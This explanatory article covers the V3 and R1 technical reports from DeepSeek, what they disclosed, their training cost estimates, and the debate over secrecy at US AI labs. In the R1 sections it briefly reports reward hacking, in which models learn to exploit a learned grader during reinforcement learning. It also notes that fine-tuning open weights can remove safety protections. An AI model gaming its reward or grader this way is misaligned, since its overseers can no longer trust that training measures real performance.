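# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reports and the debate over secrecy at US AI labs

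## What DeepSeek's reports disclosed and what US labs withheld

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language models DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Each came with a technical report, which developers usually publish without outside review. The two reports described the models' design, the amount of text used to train them and, for V3, a training-compute cost of $5.576 million. At the time, the leading US labs withheld most of these details about their own best models, and the contrast started an argument about secrecy in AI research.

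DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded, and High-Flyer finances it.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Researchers also measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations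 performed.

### The V3 report

DeepSeek posted the V3 report in the last week of December 2024 and a revised copy in February 2025. DeepSeek (2024) put the model's size at 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion (the active parameters). Each token uses only a fraction of the total because V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends it through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. V3 has 61 layers. All but the first three contain 256 experts plus one that every token uses, and a router picks 8 of the 256 for each token. An outside engineer can use these numbers to estimate the cost of running the model before renting any hardware, since the memory has to hold all 671 billion parameters, while the arithmetic per token grows with the number of active parameters.

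If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the GPUs that host them fall behind while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, a number the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters trained on 578 billion tokens, the score rose from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 70.7 to 74.5 on GSM8K, a maths test, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The rule takes a few lines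 of code, so any team already training a mixture of experts could try it.

Others could also copy V3's method of reducing attention memory. While generating text, a model stores "keys" and "values" for every earlier token to use in computing the next one, and with long texts these fill much of the GPU's memory. V3 stores and computes with a compressed version instead. DeepSeek published all the dimensions, so readers can calculate the saving. With 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, an ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 512 for the compressed vector and 64 for a part of the key that carries the token's position, 576 in all, or about one fifty-seventh as many. DeepSeek had already used the technique in its previous model, V2. A company that runs chatbots could use it to fit more or longer conversations on the same chips, though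 it would normally have to build the design in before training.

The passage on 8-bit training may be the most valuable one for a rival lab, because it describes both the problems DeepSeek encountered and how it fixed them. The common format at the time used 16 bits per number. Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of the main calculations, but the range is so narrow that a few outlying values can make the rest inaccurate. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups (128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters), so that an outlier affects only its own group. Its engineers also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision in its running sums, so they moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms, the interval at which this fix starts to work. A few sensitive parts, such as attention and the router, stayed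 in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models over roughly a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The eight GPUs in each machine exchanged data at 160 gigabytes per second, but traffic between machines ran at 50, and without changes the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing. The V3 report describes how DeepSeek reduced that delay. The router sends each token to at most four machines, a scheduling method named DualPipe runs communication and computation at the same time, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip are reserved for moving data. A team with similarly restricted chips could copy this design. The report also advises chip makers to handle communication on a separate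 processor, use more precision when adding up the results of 8-bit calculations, and support separate scaling factors for small groups of numbers in hardware. These changes would benefit any lab that bought the resulting chips, including DeepSeek's competitors.

DeepSeek also published V3's hyper-parameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for 10 trillion tokens, and fell to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion. The batch grew from 3,072 text sequences to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens. Labs often pay for trial runs to find such values, and a newcomer can start from these instead. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll the training back to an earlier state, which is some evidence that the settings are sound at this scale.

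DeepSeek explained much less about the 14.8 trillion training tokens. It had raised the share of mathematics and code since V2 and included more languages, but it named no sources. The token count still allows an estimate of the training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported the compute as 2.788 million GPU-hours and noted that this covered only the final training run, which produced the released model, and not the earlier experiments.

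### The R1 report

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024, and had disclosed little about its method beyond the use of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights and a report on 20 January 2025.

In its central experiment, DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no worked examples to imitate. The reward came from two rule-based checks. The first tested whether the answer was right, by comparing a final number with the known solution or running the model's code against test cases. The second tested whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade the answers, because a model can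 learn to exploit the grader's flaws during training, a problem known as reward hacking. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), came from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Older methods train an additional network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score, and then reinforce answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without that network. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, the rules give them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each answer *i* receives an "advantage":

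$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This is the answer's distance from the group's average, in standard deviations. If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four answers are right, each right one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the unusual result always changes the model most. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. The full objective also limits how far one update can usefully shift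 the probability of any token, and it penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Anyone with a base model and a stock of questions with checkable answers could try this, without paying people to write out reasoning.

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To get a model fit for ordinary users, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and used four stages:

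1. Fine-tune it on a few thousand long, readable solutions.
2. Apply reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Have the resulting model write many solutions and keep the correct ones, about 600,000. Add about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and the like, and fine-tune the base model afresh on the whole set of roughly 800,000.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again across all kinds of request, with learned graders for those that no rule can check.

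DeepSeek then used the 800,000 samples for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released those too. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distillation from R1 worked better than reinforcement learning on the small model itself. The report also described failed approaches, including a tree search like those used in game-playing programs. Developers seldom publish their failures, and doing so here probably saved others some computing time.

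Version 1 of the R1 report omitted the learning rate for the reinforcement learning, the number of answers per group, the number of questions and the cost. Readers in January 2025 had the method and the finished weights but would have had to guess the settings.

### What the *Nature* paper added

DeepSeek published the training settings eight months later in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper that appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. For R1-Zero, the paper gives a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 16 answers per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and accuracy jumped at the change. This jump is probably why R1-Zero's AIME score is 77.9% in *Nature* and 71.0% in the January report.

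The January formula for GRPO included a symbol for the limit on each update but gave no value. Guo and colleagues later disclosed that they had set it to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage, and they warned that a low value degrades the model because it discards the learning signal from many tokens. Implementations of the older method that GRPO simplifies commonly use about 0.2, so someone who had used that value in January would probably have got a weaker model without knowing why.

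The paper also gives scores for each intermediate model, so other developers can see how much making the output readable reduced performance. The first one, trained from the readable examples, scored 59.0% on AIME, and the later stages raised the final R1 to 79.8%. In the last stage, Guo and colleagues used the learned graders only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The supplement lists the number of questions used for reinforcement learning (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general ones) and gives the size of the fine-tuning set as 804,745 samples. It also has the first table of R1's training cost.

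Guo and colleagues also added a discussion of safety. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its protections. DeepSeek released samples of the training data, and *Nature* published the reviewers' comments. In documents that accompanied the paper, the company's researchers denied that R1's success had depended on training on the output of rival models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that by submitting to peer review DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

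In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the R1 report on the preprint server with a much longer version that includes this supplementary material. Readers who mistake this version for the January 2025 original will overestimate how open the company was at the time.

### What the US labs published

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set a precedent for secrecy 21 months before V3. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those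 concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

Some of what OpenAI published was scientifically interesting. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final training error from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, using a curve of the form *L*(*C*) = *aC*^b + *c*. But they plotted compute only relative to GPT-4's, so outsiders could see that the prediction had worked but not how much compute the run used. In the May 2024 edition of their transparency index, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosure of data size. Their *OpenAI: GPT-4* scorecard justifies the score by citing the passage that lists what OpenAI withheld. V3's report covers almost every item on that list, but is weakest on dataset construction.

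US labs disclosed little about how they built the models that V3 and R1 competed with. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o and o1 mainly reported safety tests and safeguards, and described the training data only in broad categories. Anthropic's document on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an addendum to an earlier model card and contained mostly test scores and safety evaluations. Google's Gemini 1.5 report disclosed a little more. It said that the model was a mixture of experts and named the type of chip, but did not give the number of parameters or training tokens. In its own comparison tables, DeepSeek had to put dashes for the architecture and parameter counts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

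Llama 3.1 is the only American model whose size is listed in the V3 report's tables. Meta had published about as much as DeepSeek did, five months earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reported that the largest model had 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek left readers to work out the compute total for V3. Meta's paper also broke the training data down by broad type and described the hardware failures that had interrupted the run. V3 drew more attention partly because it beat Llama 3.1 on most of DeepSeek's tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

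The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, disclosed more than either company. With OLMo 2, whose first models appeared in November 2024, it released the weights, the training data, the code and copies of the models saved during training, so that others could repeat the whole process. The models were much smaller, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Ai2 had no comparable commercial lead to protect.

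| Model | Size (parameters) | Training tokens | Training compute | Data sources | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours | Not named | Open |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Same as V3 | V3's, plus about 800,000 samples | Not given | Samples described by type | Open |
| GPT-4 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | "Public" and "licensed" | Closed |
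| GPT-4o, o1 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Broad categories | Closed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Broad categories | Closed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, chip type given | Broad categories | Closed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Shares by broad type | Open |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | About 5 trillion | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Full dataset released | Open |

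## What commentators concluded from the contrast

Most of the argument about secrecy dates from the eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Some commentators concluded that the US labs could have published their methods but chose not to. Others replied that DeepSeek had also been selective about what it published. People at the US labs and some security analysts had argued since 2023 that withholding methods was the right policy. DeepSeek's success did not obviously refute their argument.

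### Secrecy as a choice

On the day of the release, Jim Fan, a senior researcher at Nvidia, posted that a non-US company was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive. OpenAI's founders had said in 2015 that they would share their research, and Reuven Cohen, an AI developer in Toronto, called the reversal deeply ironic in Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025). In HeraldNet's *How China's DeepSeek opened up AI better than OpenAI*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of OpenAI, found the R1 paper more transparent than anything from OpenAI since GPT-3, the 2020 model whose size OpenAI did publish.

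In a LinkedIn post of 24 January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told readers who thought China was overtaking the US that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones" (quoted by Capacity Media in *Meta’s AI chief*). DeepSeek had used Llama and PyTorch, a free programming library, both from Meta. It had also added its own ideas and published them, so everyone else could use them. LeCun's conclusion was convenient for Meta, which released open weights itself, and "surpassing" was too strong for January 2025. *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), found that R1 matched o1 in reasoning but was worse in many other cases. OpenAI had also already announced results for a stronger model, o3. Still, LeCun's argument works even if open models are slightly behind, as long as a lab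 that publishes can stay close. DeepSeek has done so, and in August 2026 Fortune (2026) put open models perhaps a few months behind closed ones.

The best early evidence that publication helped anyone comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2. In January 2025 he wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that Ai2's OLMo team was already taking inspiration from V3's techniques. He estimated that only three to five other labs had done this kind of optimization well. He thought the report was probably more valuable than the weights, since few users would run such a large model themselves. He added that once people know an approach works, they will risk more money on it, even if they copy none of the details. The earlier V2 paper also helped Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, who applied its training setup to his own models, according to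 ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng.

In that interview, the reporter asked Liang whether rivals would quickly copy the attention method that V2 had introduced. Liang answered that closed source gives only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He said there were no secrets in technology, though copying it takes time and money. He thought DeepSeek's protection was its team and the know-how its members had built up together. He said the company lost nothing by publishing papers, and that openness earned respect and attracted people because engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He also wanted Chinese companies to start contributing to research after thirty years of relying on other countries' advances.

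A hedge fund was funding DeepSeek at the time. By May 2026 Liang had to persuade outside investors, and he made the case to them in financial terms. A transcript of the meeting leaked that July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces it with a warning that software transcribed the meeting and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. However, Li and Wen (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents.

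According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. Liang equated this with a sixfold return, which would fit a server life of five years (60 months / 10 = 6). If serving a million tokens costs DeepSeek *c*, it charges about 6*c*. Another company can download the same weights, but it can undercut DeepSeek only if its own costs are below 6*c*, and Liang said that no other host managed this. A lab that released its weights and charged 100*c* could lose its customers to a host with costs of 20*c*. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot check the multiple. If it is about right, a company with unusually low expenses and modest margins loses little by releasing its weights, while one that needs high margins to pay for its research loses a good deal more.

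The main objection is that a challenger gains more from publishing than a leader does. Chinese researchers and investors discussed this at a closed-door meeting on 26 January 2025, and Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated a summary of it in *DeepSeek*. The participants estimated that followers need about a tenth of the compute, since the leader has already done the exploration. A leader that publishes helps its rivals save this compute and learns few new methods in return. DeepSeek was little known and short of chips, so it had less to lose by publishing and more recognition to gain.

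Both sides can find support in the history. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, yet Google is still one of the leading labs. Liu (2026) reported in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* that Liang told the investors DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open. But DeepSeek has never held a clear lead, so nobody knows whether it would keep publishing if it did.

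### Selective disclosure

Dick Blankvoort and Mark Dingemanse, who work on the European Open Source AI Index, published a sceptical assessment on 25 January 2025. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) accepted that DeepSeek's reports were more detailed than those of several other developers, but they classed the models as open weights at best, because DeepSeek had released neither the training data nor enough code to repeat the training. They suspected that DeepSeek was withholding the data strategically. If its main advantage is its carefully filtered data, keeping that data private lets it publish its methods without worrying that a better competitor will soon appear. On this view, DeepSeek was open where openness carried little competitive risk, and the US labs differ from it mainly in how much they consider worth hiding.

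Some of DeepSeek's admirers partly agreed. Lambert said that AI companies like to show off their computing power, partly to recruit, and that a Chinese company under export controls had an obvious reason to advertise how much it could do with little computing power. He said he would probably do the same. Liang's remarks about respect and recruits are consistent with this.

Patel and colleagues made a sharper accusation on 31 January, writing that DeepSeek had deliberately left the compute out of the R1 paper because the figure would have revealed that it had more GPUs than its story suggested. This was a guess about motive, and later evidence counts against it. The compute table that DeepSeek published in *Nature* that September gives R1 a total far below V3's, so the guess can be right only if the table leaves out a great deal. Patel and colleagues also accused DeepSeek of omitting the benchmarks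 on which R1 did not lead. This is wrong, or at least much too sweeping, since the January report's own comparison shows o1 ahead by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

DeepSeek's handling of information about its business better supports the charge of selectivity. One investor who took part in the 2026 funding talks told Liu that he had stayed out because DeepSeek disclosed too little about its commercial plans and how investors would get their money back. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leaked transcript that he paused a new funding round. But many companies guard their finances, and researchers don't need DeepSeek's business plan to train a mixture-of-experts model.

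The missing training data is a more serious problem for researchers, though less serious than Blankvoort and Dingemanse thought. Anyone with enough GPUs can download the weights, count the parameters and rerun the benchmarks, and other teams can try the load-balancing rule or GRPO on their own models. The two researchers were therefore wrong to write that nobody could verify any of the reports' claims without the data and code. Outsiders cannot check the training history, including what the text contained, how many tokens there were and how many GPU-hours the run took. Blankvoort and Dingemanse also complained that no one had peer-reviewed the reports, but that stopped being true for R1 in September 2025.

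The sceptics are right that DeepSeek and the US labs differ only in how much they disclose, but the difference is large. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data and nearly everything else about the model. DeepSeek's methods are also just as useful to those who copy them even if the company published them out of self-interest.

### The case for withholding

OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details but did not elaborate. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, explained them in an interview with The Verge in March 2023. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He conceded that safety was less pressing than competition then, but expected this to change as models became more capable. He also said that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to share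 its research so freely in its early years, because it makes no sense to give AI away if it is going to become extremely powerful.

When OpenAI released the preview of o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, again citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that this concern was justified. R1's reasoning is visible, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that anyone could now use it to train their own reasoning model.

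Others applied the argument to countries as well as companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that failing to protect research secrets was probably the likeliest way for China to stay competitive. SemiAnalysis expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately, and there is no reason Chinese labs should be slower to copy Western ones. After R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tighter controls on chips, which are much harder to copy than a training method.

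One argument against secrecy is that it protects a method only until rivals rediscover it. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the o1 preview. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would make the discovery less independent. Lambert expected many teams to build o1-style models at a tenth of OpenAI's cost now that they knew such models existed, and a company cannot hide the existence of a product it sells.

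Defenders of withholding can answer that four months is worth a lot to a company whose customers pay for the best model available, and that DeepSeek might have needed only two with a published recipe. The competitive argument requires only that copying take time and money, and Liang himself said that it does. But the same argument implies that the case for secrecy weakens as a method ages. By January 2025 GPT-4 was nearly two years old, and OpenAI still had not published its size.

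The safety argument is harder to test. A parameter count is of little use to someone planning an attack, and better training methods mostly help organizations that already have thousands of GPUs. Open weights are probably the larger risk, because users can remove the safeguards. A lab worried about misuse could therefore publish its methods and keep its weights closed. But Sutskever was mainly concerned with much more powerful systems, and publishing the methods for those might be dangerous. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, has said little in reply. The company says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, but ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors.

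Secrecy may also reduce American influence. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee in 2025 that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot more than 800 million times in March, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT. In his view, China was now distributing near-frontier models around the world quickly and for free. That is a good argument for giving people free access to American models, and perhaps for releasing weights, but a weaker one for publishing methods, since a US lab could offer a free model without explaining how it trained it.

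### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company owes the scientific community whose work it uses. Much of the rest is about whether DeepSeek's cost figure was honest and informative, and whether the company disclosed enough to change what others do.

Lambert considered V3's GPU-hours a very useful measure of efficiency but called it deceptive to treat their market price, $5.576 million, as the cost of the model. Patel and colleagues thought the company's real spending was far higher. If the $5.576 million figure is accurate within its stated limits, DeepSeek disclosed something its US competitors guarded closely, and commentators who saw a rebuke to secrecy have a good example. The figure is instead evidence of selective disclosure if it mainly misled people. It also matters to those who defend withholding research, because the cheaper a method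 makes training, the more a lab gives away by publishing it.

In January 2025, everyone was still forecasting the effects of the disclosure. Participants at the closed-door meeting in China had heard that Meta was trying to reproduce DeepSeek's work, and Schneider and colleagues recorded a prediction that other companies might no longer be able to keep their good models hidden. However, rivals could copy everything in the two reports without publishing any figures about their own models.

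## What the $5.6 million figure counts and leaves out

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU-hours used in V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours (3.7 days on 2,048 H800s), so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer texts added 119,000. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a chatbot, added 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek cautioned in the next sentence of the report that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, which are test runs that vary one component to measure its effect.

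Data Center Dynamics pointed out in *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* that DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so the $2 an hour is a notional price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips, which would put the same run at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Because the dollar figure depends on the assumed rate, the number of GPU-hours is more informative.

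### Whether the hours are plausible

Outsiders can check whether the reported GPU-hours fit the model, even though only DeepSeek has the training logs. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU. The H800's maximum at 16-bit precision is 989 trillion, so V3 ran at about a third of it, which is unremarkable. The research institute Epoch AI measured the run against the higher 8-bit maximum and got 23%. Its *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concluded that the hours were, if anything, high for such a model, and that there was no evidence of underreporting.

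*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the original report. This shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also arrived at about 2.5 million GPU-hours using general formulas for training cost.

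The token count is the weak point of the estimate because outsiders can't verify it from the weights. Even so, there is a limit to how wrong the total could be. For the run to have cost ten times as much as reported, DeepSeek would have had to train on about 148 trillion tokens or run its chips at about 3% of their capacity.

V3 was cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 405B because it used fewer GPU hours. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model.

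| | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Average operations per second per GPU | About 340 trillion | About 340 trillion | 1.0 |
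| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.3 million | $62 million | 11.6 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's chips did no more work per second than Meta's, even though V3 used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its calculations. The speeds the two companies measured during training are also close. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per GPU, and Zhao and colleagues gave 385 trillion for V3.

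DeepSeek's engineering still mattered. Epoch AI estimated that if all the traffic between V3's experts had gone over the slowest links, the first leg of that traffic alone would have taken more than 11 days, and all the legs together could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek's work on communication and 8-bit training kept idle chips from cancelling out the benefit of a sparse model.

V3's small number of active parameters explains its low training cost but not its performance. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the gap to V3's better algorithms and thought better data might also have contributed.

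### What the total leaves out

Some of the excluded experiments were large. The load-balancing test took two training runs of a 229-billion-parameter model, each on 578 billion tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, V2, which was about the same size, needed 155 billion operations per token, compared with 250 billion for V3. If the test model needed as many as V2, the two runs together used about 5% as much compute as V3's pre-training. The 8-bit trials on a model of similar size, over roughly a trillion tokens, would have added another 8%. DeepSeek also reported other experiments, and may have run some that it did not report.

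Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute of the reported run. At $2 per GPU hour, that would be $11 million to $22 million on top of the $5.6 million. He based this on labs' usual practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs before a big one. His team at Ai2 had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release, Tülu 3, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

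Later data from other companies suggest that Lambert's range was reasonable, or perhaps a little low. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. They put OpenAI's share in 2024 at 9.6%. If V3's final run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on research compute, that spending would total between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all the models a company released in about a year, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one model.

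During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from an internal model of the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training are far too few to have also covered training that model. Its training cost is unknown, but if the model resembled the R1 that DeepSeek released, including it would add about 5% to V3's GPU-hours.

The total excludes staff, data and failed runs. The V3 paper has 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs would cost about $61 million to buy at the $30,000 market price he gives for an H100, before electricity. DeepSeek could use the chips for other work afterwards, so it is fairer to charge V3 an hourly rent than the full purchase price, though that rent is not the cost of getting started.

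The largest figures in the debate cover the whole company. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. DeepSeek shared the GPUs with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They attributed both figures to their own analysis and kept the details in a paid product, so most readers cannot check them. They were confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million. The $1.6 billion works out to $32,000 per GPU, near the market price of an H100, so the estimate is probably about as reliable as the GPU count behind it.

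Zhao and colleagues later wrote that V3's network could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000. This doesn't contradict the figure of 50,000 GPUs, since Patel and colleagues thought those were spread over several sites.

Even if the $1.6 billion figure is exactly right, it covers far more than V3, whose training used about 4% of those GPUs for less than two months. Lambert's estimate that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million also covers more than V3. Patel and colleagues likened the $6 million headline to mistaking the price of one item on a bill of materials for the price of the whole product, but using the company's total spending as the cost of V3 would overstate it.

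### The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared V3's final training run with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model. He declined to give an exact figure for Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure at face value, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for that amount what cost US companies billions.

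He argued that V3 was on the existing trend at best. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best US models, by a gap equivalent to another factor of two in cost. A model like V3 should therefore cost about one-eighth as much as a US model trained a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost only about one-fifth as much. Sonnet would have to have cost $45 million for V3 to be on the trend.

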